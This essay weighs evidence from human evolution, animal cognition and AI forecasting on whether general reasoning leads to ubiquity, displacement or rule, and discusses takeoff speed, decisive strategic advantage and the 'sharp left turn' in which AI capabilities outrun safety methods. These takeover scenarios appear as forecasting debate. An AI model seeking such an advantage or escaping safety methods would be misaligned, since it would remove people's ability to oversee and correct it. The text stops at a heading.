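# Would general reasoning come to dominate the world? Evidence from evolution, history and AI

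## What it would mean for general reasoning to dominate

General reasoning is the ability to work out what to do across many domains, including unfamiliar ones, unlike a skill tied to one kind of task, such as a bat's echolocation. Humans have far more of it than any other animal. Several companies are trying to build machines with at least as much, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Biologists, historians, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a capability, once strong, spreads everywhere, displaces its rivals, or puts one group in charge of everyone else.

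"Strong" here means transformative. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used that word in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The rise of humans is the obvious precedent, but people disagree about what it shows. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) draws a discouraging lesson from evolution, arguing that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, that mass extinctions have not preferentially spared clever species, and that only general intelligence creates existential threats to the species that has it. This is compatible with the usual story of human success, which is about land, energy and output rather than how long a lineage lasts. Humans lead on output even though bacteria have the better record of survival, so whether general reasoning wins depends largely on which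 measure is meant.

Forecasts about AI have a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the disagreement over dates to people forecasting different things. In a 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

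### Are humans general reasoners?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Much of the exchange, recorded in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), concerned chess. LeCun argued that people play chess badly because they lack the memory and speed that machines have to search the tree of possible moves.

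A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since a programmer can now write a much stronger program without great difficulty. They think humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks that mattered for survival, but mistake that range for all possible tasks because they cannot perceive what lies outside it.

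Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment. A general one has an architecture that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks brains approximately meet this standard, though he granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He was impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

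Both sides can be right, because they have different sets of problems in mind. Humans can master almost none of the computable functions, but dominating a planet doesn't require mastering them all. Competition is over the problems that arise in this world, such as finding food, curing diseases and winning wars, and humans can handle a very wide range of those. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego adopt a similarly modest standard in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises it, general intelligence requires breadth across domains and real depth within them, but not perfection or universal mastery. The four conclude that current language models already meet this standard.

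Psychologists had a version of this argument decades earlier. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) distinguished "dedicated" intelligence, which solves a predefined set of problems, from "improvisational" intelligence, which comes up with solutions to new ones. The second is close to general reasoning as defined above. They held that humans have both, but that dedicated programs, such as those for learning grammar, choosing mates and finding the way home, account for a very large proportion of human thought and action. Improvisation might itself come from combining many such programs in an architecture that tracks where each piece of information applies.

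One argument for this picture, which *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* recounts, is that a mind with no specialised procedures would have to evaluate every conceivable course of action, and the possibilities multiply so fast that its owner would never act. *Darwin in Mind* (2011) cites associative learning as evidence against a mind made wholly of specialised parts. One simple equation, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, accounts for results from foraging honeybees, goldfish avoiding harm and humans drawing inferences. Under this rule, an animal corrects its expectations in proportion to its error. These results are good evidence that some mental machinery is general, but weaker evidence about general *reasoning*, since goldfish have the machinery too.

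The effects of improvisation on the world matter more here than how a mind comes to improvise, though the latter has some bearing on how suddenly the capability could appear. If generality is made up of specialised parts, it might grow gradually as they accumulate, although a late addition that coordinates the others could still make a large difference.

### Four senses of dominance

People use "dominate" for at least four outcomes.

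- Ubiquity: the capability is present or in use almost everywhere, as writing is today.
- Reshaping: much of the world's output, energy use or land use depends on the capability, as the human food supply depends on farming.
- Displacement: rivals without the capability shrink, retreat or disappear, as working horses disappeared from city streets after motor vehicles arrived.
- Rule: one actor, or a small group, controls the rest, as a colonial government controls a conquered people.

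Something can easily spread widely or reshape the world without giving anyone the power to rule it. Writing is everywhere, but nobody rules by owning it, and farmers feed the world but mostly do not govern it. A precedent may therefore be excellent evidence for one outcome and no evidence for another. People often move from arguing that AI will reshape the world, for which there is plenty of historical evidence, to arguing that it will rule, for which there is much less.

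Motive also matters more for some outcomes than for others. In the same podcast, LeCun objected to fears of superintelligent AI on the ground that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. This is a fair point about whether AI itself would rule. It is a weak argument against displacement, since people who bought cars displaced horses without intending to. People who want to dominate could also use a powerful AI to do so, even if the AI had no such desire.

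### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting general reasoning to dominate, in its full form, runs as follows.

1. One capability helps in nearly every domain.
2. It beats specialised rivals by a wide margin.
3. Its gains accumulate or feed on themselves.
4. Rivals cannot copy it or resist it in time.

People cite evidence like Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherers and airliners to support the claim that one capability helps nearly everywhere. The claim about specialised rivals is more contentious, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject it. Their argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single algorithm works best for every problem. An algorithm outperforms others by fitting the particular problem it is used on. They also argue that spreading a finite amount of energy over more and more tasks leaves less for each, approaching zero. They see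 the same trade-off in biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal set for any one of them. They expect it in AI markets too, where buyers will drop models that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the domain that matters to them.

Specialists do seem to have the advantage over general reasoners on tasks that stay the same and matter enough to justify a specialist. But when a problem is new, no specialist for it exists yet, so even a mediocre general solution has no specialist to compete with. General reasoners can also build specialists. People built the programs that beat Carlsen, and humans, who cannot outswim fish, make nets. The relevant comparison is therefore between the specialist and the general reasoner with its tools, and on that comparison losing at chess to one's own software is only a minor defeat. The no-free-lunch theorem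 has little bearing on this because it concerns performance over all possible problems, and the problems people face share a good deal of structure.

In humans, gains build up through cumulative culture, knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. In AI, the most discussed possibility is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human research labour could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If so, AI would reshape the world whether or not anyone ended up in charge.

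Rule depends on the last step, that rivals cannot copy or resist in time. This step conflicts with ubiquity, because a capability usually becomes ubiquitous when others copy it, and each successful copy weakens the monopoly of whoever had it first. If general reasoning will soon be everywhere because it is so easy to reproduce, that is a reason to doubt that any one group will rule by means of it. Anyone who argues that a single project will keep it to itself needs to explain what would stop others from copying it.

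An exception that matters for AI is that an owner can let everybody use a capability without giving anybody a copy of it. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Those users used it through OpenAI's servers and did not gain a model of their own. Use can spread widely while control stays concentrated, as long as nobody else can build something comparable.

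Rivals who fail to copy may still resist by forming alliances, withholding supplies or going to war. They act "in time" if they catch up or organise before the leader can turn its lead into control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A smaller lead may make its holder very rich without giving it control over everyone else.

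### Takeoff and how to measure it

Much of the argument about accumulating gains and rivals in AI is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories are easy to understand but hard to apply, because people disagree about when a takeoff starts and ends.

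Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based on the economy instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years must end first because any four-year interval containing a one-year doubling would normally show a doubling too. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 per cent. The world economy has recently grown at roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles output in about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be far faster than any global growth that people alive today have experienced.

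AI Impacts applied the same ratio to the past in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It searched long-run estimates of world output for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many, and found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Figures for such early periods are sparse reconstructions, and AI Impacts treats the older case as less certain. Perhaps more surprisingly, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this test.

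The test can also mislead about AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and points out that the AI part may have little effect on total output until it is nearly transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of output and this part grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. After two years total output is up by only 16 per cent. Soon afterwards it begins its first one-year doubling, without having completed a four-year doubling first. Christiano's test would class this takeoff as fast, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate throughout.

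The speed of improvement, or how much better the best systems get each year, is separate from the size of jumps. A discontinuity is a jump far above what past progress would have led one to expect, and people often measure its size by counting the years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Progress can be both steep and smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the usual vocabulary because people often say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and a smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time.

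Whether capability becomes concentrated in one project is a separate question, but it depends partly on the speed of progress. A rival six months behind the leader has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. Faster progress can therefore turn an ordinary lead into an enormous one without any discontinuity, provided the time lag doesn't shrink too.

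Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to new users, firms and countries, and its absorption into how they work. Sarma and colleagues cite studies finding that productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, but they warn that software spreads faster and that AI might help to deploy itself. They point out that, because of such lags, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

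Well-informed people expect different combinations of these quantities. In the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Christiano expects an intelligence explosion but neither a discontinuity nor a single winner, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a discontinuity. The table's compiler suspects that Kokotajlo's combination would be unstable, since a project with that much power could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. Part of the difficulty is that the table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which combines the size of a jump with concentration.

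The rise of humans, the intelligence of other animals and the spread of biological innovations mainly test whether one capability can help nearly everywhere and beat specialised rivals. Farming and industry test whether the gains from such a capability accumulate. The Iberian conquests, the American nuclear monopoly and the adoption of electricity and computers test whether rivals copy or resist in time. With AI, all four steps are in question at once.

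## How humans came to dominate the Earth

The oldest fossils that anthropologists usually assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Their faces look much like ours, but their braincases are longer and lower. *The shaping of human diversity* uses a stricter definition, which requires the full set of anatomical traits that all living people share, and places the origin between 240,000 and 200,000 years ago in one African lineage. On either date, our species existed for a very long time before it came to dominate the Earth.

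### The timeline

Several early groups of modern humans left Africa but did not last. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists traces of them in Europe from about 210,000 years ago, in south-west Asia from about 177,000 years ago and in China from 100,000 to 80,000 years ago. These groups contributed little or nothing to the genes of people alive today. Everyone whose ancestry lies outside Africa descends mostly from a small population that left about 50,000 years ago.

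Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, looked for what had changed in between. They matched 479 dated layers of human occupation from across Africa, spanning 120,000 to 14,000 years ago, to reconstructions of the local climate and vegetation. Then they compared two statistical models. In one, the conditions that suited people stayed fixed, so the habitable area changed only when the climate did. In the other, people's tolerances could change too. The second model did better in 91 of 100 runs on resampled data. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used deserts and the forests of West and Central Africa, so those who left Africa 20,000 years later could already cope with an unusually wide range of habitats.

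Hallett and colleagues doubt that a single invention or a sudden gain in intelligence explains this, because complex weapons and symbolic objects appear in Africa well before 70,000 years ago. Andrea Manica, one of the team, suggested to The New York Times (2025) that African populations had come into more contact with one another, which let ideas spread more freely. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* offers some genetic support. It describes a maternal lineage that moved north-east soon after 70,000 years ago and may have brought southern cultural traits with it. But the habitat models show where people could live and don't explain why, so greater contact remains a plausible guess.

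Humans had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago. The Neanderthals, whose ancestors had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, disappeared about 40,000 years ago. People outside Africa still carry roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so the newcomers absorbed some of them. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate, and the weakness of small, inbred populations contributed to the rest of the disappearance. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and made sophisticated tools, so this was probably a case of one general reasoner replacing another.

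Large animals are a clearer example of rivals and prey that lacked the capability. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reported in 2004 that at least 97 of the 150 genera of land mammals weighing over 44 kilograms had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived late, lost most of theirs, while Africa, where animals had lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years, lost fewer than a fifth. The climate was also changing, and specialists still disagree about how much it contributed to the extinctions on the continents. Climate is a less plausible explanation in New Zealand, where people arrived around 1300 and the moa, giant flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries.

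Humans and their livestock now make up about 94 per cent of the mass of all mammals. In 2023, Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total, their livestock about 630 million, and all wild mammals, including whales, about 60 million. The same group later estimated that, as recently as 1850, wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and domestic mammals combined.

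Each sense of dominance therefore has its own date.

| Sense | Milestone | When | Time since the first *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Neanderthals disappear | About 40,000 years ago | About 260,000 years |
| Ubiquity | People live on every continent except Antarctica | By 16,000 years ago, perhaps several thousand years earlier | About 280,000 years |
| Reshaping | People and domestic mammals outweigh wild mammals | After about 1850 | Nearly 300,000 years |
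| Rule | One group of people controls all the others | Has not happened | None |

These lags depend on when humans acquired the capability. If brains or behaviour were not fully developed until 70,000 years ago, each lag is 230,000 years shorter, which still leaves 30,000 years before the Neanderthals vanished and about 70,000 before humans and their animals outweighed wild animals. The last row applies only to humans as a species. Humans collectively do decide the fate of chimpanzees, and people usually mean this when they cite human evolution as a precedent for rule by AI, but no single human group ever acquired that control and kept it from the others.

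### Brainpower or culture

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. On one account, this explains most of human dominance, because each person remembers more, learns faster and plans further ahead than a chimpanzee. The rival account credits cumulative culture. People survive in the Arctic because they inherit designs for clothing, boats and harpoons. Without those designs, even a very clever person would probably die before working them out.

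Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two accounts by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The children were two and a half, old enough to talk but years away from school. Ten tasks involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six involved other minds, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

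On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The largest gap was in learning a trick by watching a demonstration, where the children scored 86 per cent and the chimpanzees 10. But 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded in using a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach, compared with 23 per cent of the children.

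This is good evidence that children are specially equipped, very early, to learn from other people, but weaker evidence that human reasoning about the physical world starts out no better than an ape's. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared young children with animals much further along in their development. The children also beat both ape species on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would be much closer to general reasoning.

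The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably on these tests to apes, whose brains are much bigger. Either extra brain adds little to these skills or the tasks fail to detect what it adds. Social skill also can't be sufficient by itself to produce technology. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, but dogs have no technology.

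### When culture began to accumulate

Stone tools provide a longer record for this question. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured complexity by counting the separate steps needed to make a tool. Their sample contained 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*. For comparison, they used tools that could be made without accumulated knowledge, including those made by living apes, by untrained people and by flaking stones at random. These took between one and six steps.

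According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago. They then took four to seven steps to make until about 600,000 years ago, and between five and 18 afterwards. Paige and Perreault infer that toolmakers had begun to depend on what earlier generations had worked out. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly places the earliest cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because some tools of that period, such as stone points glued to shafts, are very hard to learn to make by observation alone.

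Step counts are a rough measure, and wood and hide mostly rot, so cumulative culture could have begun earlier than the stone tools suggest. But if the date is even roughly right, any simple cultural explanation of human dominance has two problems. Cumulative culture may be older than the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, in which case both lineages had it. It would also have existed for half a million years before human habitats widened.

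Passing on knowledge is older still. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gaps in the dates of the earliest African stone-tool sites long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make the tools. Early toolmakers apparently kept the skill alive for a very long time without improving it much, so improving it must have required something more than the ability to pass skills on.

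One candidate is the number of people in contact with one another. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short by some amount, *α*, which is larger for harder skills. But their results vary, with a spread *β*, and now and then one of them surpasses the teacher. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by approximately

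−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger population contains more lucky or gifted exceptions for the next generation to copy. If *α* is eight times *β*, skill improves only in populations of more than about 1,700 people. If it is nine times *β*, the threshold is about 4,600. A slightly harder skill therefore needs a much larger population to improve. A population that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours can lose skills it once had.

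Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had much simpler tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland, and lacked bone tools that their ancestors had made. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on fishing equipment from ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the pattern is loose. Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000.

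Critics have challenged both the cases and the model. Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on how risky their food supply is than on population size, so Tasmanians may have had simple tools because simple tools were enough. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support population size as a general explanation. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* questions how such models define complexity. It instead measures how far the parts of a technique depend on one another. By this measure, an advanced hand-axe maker's way of striking a flake has six nested levels, compared with four for the earliest toolmakers. Population size matters much less under this definition. On the islands, cause and effect may also be reversed, since better fishing gear can feed more people.

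Henrich's reasoning still seems sound as an account of how skills could be lost, but it probably explains only part of why they accumulated. Brains and culture also probably each explain only part of how humans came to dominate, because better brains make it easier to understand what a teacher is doing, and having more things worth learning makes a better brain more valuable. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and regards the two as basically one faculty, because copying people usefully requires working out what they are trying to do.

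### From chimpanzees to AI

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, a short time in evolution. Humans have since travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees live in shrinking patches of forest. Many people infer that a modest change in the mechanisms underlying intelligence can have enormous effects, and that AI may make a similar leap.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dramatized this argument in "Surprised by Brains", a dialogue from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Two observers who have watched the whole history of life, but have never seen an intelligence, discuss the first talking apes. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines thousands of times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic replies that evolution has always needed millions of years,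 that hand axes are far less impressive than a dividing cell, and that chimpanzees, who share 95 per cent of their genes with these apes, ought to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic's caution sounds sensible but turns out to be completely wrong. Even the Believer underestimates brains, guessing that a billion years from now they might need only a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts.

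The dialogue shows that extrapolating from the past can fail badly when a new process takes over. It gives no way to recognise such a process in advance, because Yudkowsky wrote it knowing the outcome. One could write an equally persuasive dialogue about a supposed breakthrough that failed. Applying the dialogue to AI requires further premises.

The first of these is that the change was small. It required little genetic change and little evolutionary time, but a threefold increase in brain size is not obviously small. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to a cascade of improvements, in which better models of other minds might have led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for cleverness. He acknowledged that he was guessing at the order and had only one case to go on. He also suggested that a smooth increase can cross a threshold, as in the first nuclear reactor,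 built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In that first run the number was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away. An accumulating culture could have a similar threshold, above which each generation adds slightly more than it loses.

The second premise is that the effect was sudden. It took 300,000 years, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the history of life but extremely slow on a human timescale. Anyone who argues from this that AI's effect would also be sudden has to say on which timescale, and we can't determine that from fossils. The fossils do show that humans rose to dominance quickly compared with the evolution that came before.

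### Was evolution even trying?

Paul Christiano disputed this argument in 2018, saying that the gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects a change in what natural selection favored. Chimpanzees were selected for being good at a chimpanzee's life, in which designing technology and accumulating knowledge mattered little. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at both, but these changes were not selected for because they brought no immediate benefit, even if they would have helped distant descendants. Intelligence is also very good for groups of humans, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from passing on what they know. Human abilities rose rapidly once these skills became advantageous. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems from the start, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise without a comparable jump.

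Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, split this reply into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50 per cent probability that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent probability that humans will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AIs. He called these numbers very rough.

On the first claim, Ngo considered three reasons why no other animal has developed advanced cultural skills. He put the chance that the most important is Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour these skills, at 45 per cent. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener may be lied to. But chimpanzees behave altruistically in other ways, and such behaviour can begin among relatives and spread. Ngo put the chance that the skills are too complex to evolve without a better brain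 first at 15 per cent.

Ngo gave the remaining 40 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are of little use until an animal is already clever, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland on the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of acquiring a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten transmissions on average, compared with about 20 if the chance is 95 per cent. Halving the errors doubles how long a skill lasts, so steady improvement in memory or attention could abruptly increase the value of culture. This would count against Christiano's argument, because something similar could happen to AI even if its developers had been aiming at usefulness all along.

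Ngo disputed the second claim, arguing that researchers overlook things too. Much of the field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* (1969). He also doubted that other technologies, where sudden jumps are rare, are a good guide to machine learning. Engineers design the parts of a bridge, but a training algorithm sets most of the details of a neural network, in ways researchers do not understand well. Researchers may be unable to specify the ability they want, and may have to train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the ability develops as a result. They would then resemble evolution more than Christiano supposed. Cheaper computing could also make the jump from an overlooked idea larger, because the later someone finds the idea, the more computing power they can use with it.

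These are good reasons to expect some surprises, but Ngo also noted, in support of Christiano, that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal such as a chimpanzee has to do everything its life demands by itself. An AI that lacks one crucial skill can still earn money, which gives its makers a reason to find the missing skill and a record of progress along the way. Christiano's reply therefore works better for economic usefulness than for any particular ability, which could still appear abruptly.

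### Does AI have a bottleneck like the one culture removed?

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks the evolutionary comparison should be dropped. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* he responds to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly advance beyond the methods that keep AI safe. He argues that animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture allowed humans to pass on some of what they learned.

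Pope estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it would advance some 100,000 times faster than genes. On this view, individual brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up sharply when people could build on one another's work.

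According to Pope, AI developers have no such store of discarded learning to recover, because they put most of their computation into one large training run rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping a single adjustment. They usually train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computation than its predecessor that recovering the earlier models' learning would add little. If the increase is tenfold each time, for instance, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much computation as the newest one. Pope accepts that AI could still take off quickly, by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data. He thinks these routes deserve study in their own right and would produce a smaller relative jump than culture did.

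Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that humans' rapid rise is some evidence against gradual AI progress, because people would reasonably have cited the opposite history, in which humans took millions of years to build civilisation in small, even steps, as a sign that AI will be gradual. He also sees AI that does AI research, or gathers its own training data, as closely analogous to humans teaching their children, which is the mechanism Pope credits with that rapid rise. An AI takeoff lasting a few years would fit the historical pattern, in which agriculture lasted millennia before industry, and industry lasted centuries before the information age.

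Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence. But Pope has a point about how much weight it deserves, because a precedent loses most of its force once we know what caused it and that the cause is absent in the new case. The series of shrinking periods is also rather easy to produce, since the person making it chooses the milestones.

We do not know what caused humans' rise to dominance, which is a problem for Pope. His explanation requires a closed channel for passing on learned behaviour to have suddenly opened. But many animals pass on behaviour by example, and stone tools suggest that human ancestors kept a tradition going for well over a million years before it began to build up. People spread into the forests and deserts only half a million years after that. It looks more as if our ancestors overcame several obstacles one after another, perhaps by developing accurate copying,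 language and contact between groups. An explanation with several parts is harder to rule out for AI, because one would have to show that none of them has a counterpart in AI development.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher cited by Mowshowitz, observed that the language models of 2023 could not learn autonomously as humans do, and that later systems probably would. When a model works something out for one user, it does not ordinarily become better at it for other users. Some of that knowledge gets into later training, but much of it is lost, much as what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. If millions of copies could reliably pool what they learned each day, the gain might resemble the one Pope attributes to culture. AI models already start from a vast store of human writing that no early human had, so their gain would presumably be smaller, though nobody has a good estimate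 of how much smaller.

The question of who would benefit remains. Commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Hanson said that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes cannot cross from one species to another. Within humanity, innovations spread by imitation as well as by displacement, which limited the advantage of whoever had them first. Yudkowsky replied that people could not install an AI's improved mental machinery in their own heads. That seems right, and it is a reason to fear for humans as a group. But Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the other AIs. The gap between humans and chimpanzees does not settle that question, because chimpanzees were never in a position to copy humans' advantages.

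Neanderthals met *Homo sapiens* and had children with them, and some archaeologists think they also copied *Homo sapiens* ornaments and blades. If so, copying was not enough to save them, perhaps because there were too few of them or because they started too late.

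## Intelligence in other animals, and why only one species built technology

Neanderthals and modern humans inherited most of their intelligence from the same ancestors, so together they are little more than one case of intelligence evolving. Crows and octopuses are more informative. Our last common ancestor with crows was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago, and our last with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Any intelligence we share with these animals, beyond the little those ancestors had, must have evolved separately, which biologists call convergent evolution.

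### What evolved more than once

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, count crows, elephants and octopuses among the impressively intelligent animals outside our line of descent. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007) makes a similar case for dolphins and whales, whose large brains evolved along a different path from those of primates.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
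|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | Make and use tools, follow another's gaze |
| Elephants, dolphins | Roughly 100 million years ago | Learn from one another; elephants use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors |
| Crows, parrots | About 320 million years ago | Make tools, plan, count |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Solve puzzles, unscrew jars, carry shells as shields |

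The best-known experiment involved Betty, a New Caledonian crow kept in Oxford. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik placed a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube, where Betty could not reach the handle with her beak, and supplied one straight wire and one hooked wire. When another crow removed the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket. When later given only straight wires, she made a hook and got the food in nine out of ten trials. Nobody had trained her to do this. But Christian Rutz and colleagues found in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend the twigs they use as tools, so Betty may have applied an old habit to a new material.

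A second experiment tested planning, one of the abilities that *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (2019) lists for the crow family. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues had scrub-jays spend alternate mornings in two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds pine nuts that they could hide in either room. The jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. They were not hungry at the time, so they seem to have stored food for the next morning.

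Both species did well at tasks close to what they do in the wild, where New Caledonian crows make tools and scrub-jays hide food. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (2017) gives this as a reason to doubt that crows have a general system for solving new problems. The study instead measured how much information crows can hold in mind at once, an ability with no obvious link to any one way of life, and found their capacity comparable to that of monkeys. This is better evidence of a general ability, although a good memory is only one part of reasoning.

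We also risk finding convergence because we describe very different abilities with the same word. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticises comparative psychologists for treating intelligence as a single quantity that many lineages have reached, much as several evolved wings. Wings are easy to compare because they all have to produce lift. It is less clear that an octopus opening a jar and a jay hiding nuts are solving the same kind of problem.

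Still, some of the tests are hard to pass by simple habit. *Time in mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, learned that one cue had different meanings in different settings. After a delay, they saw cues that looked identical and could choose correctly only by recalling the circumstances in which they had learned each meaning. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the brain region mammals depend on for this sort of memory.

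### Two routes to a clever brain

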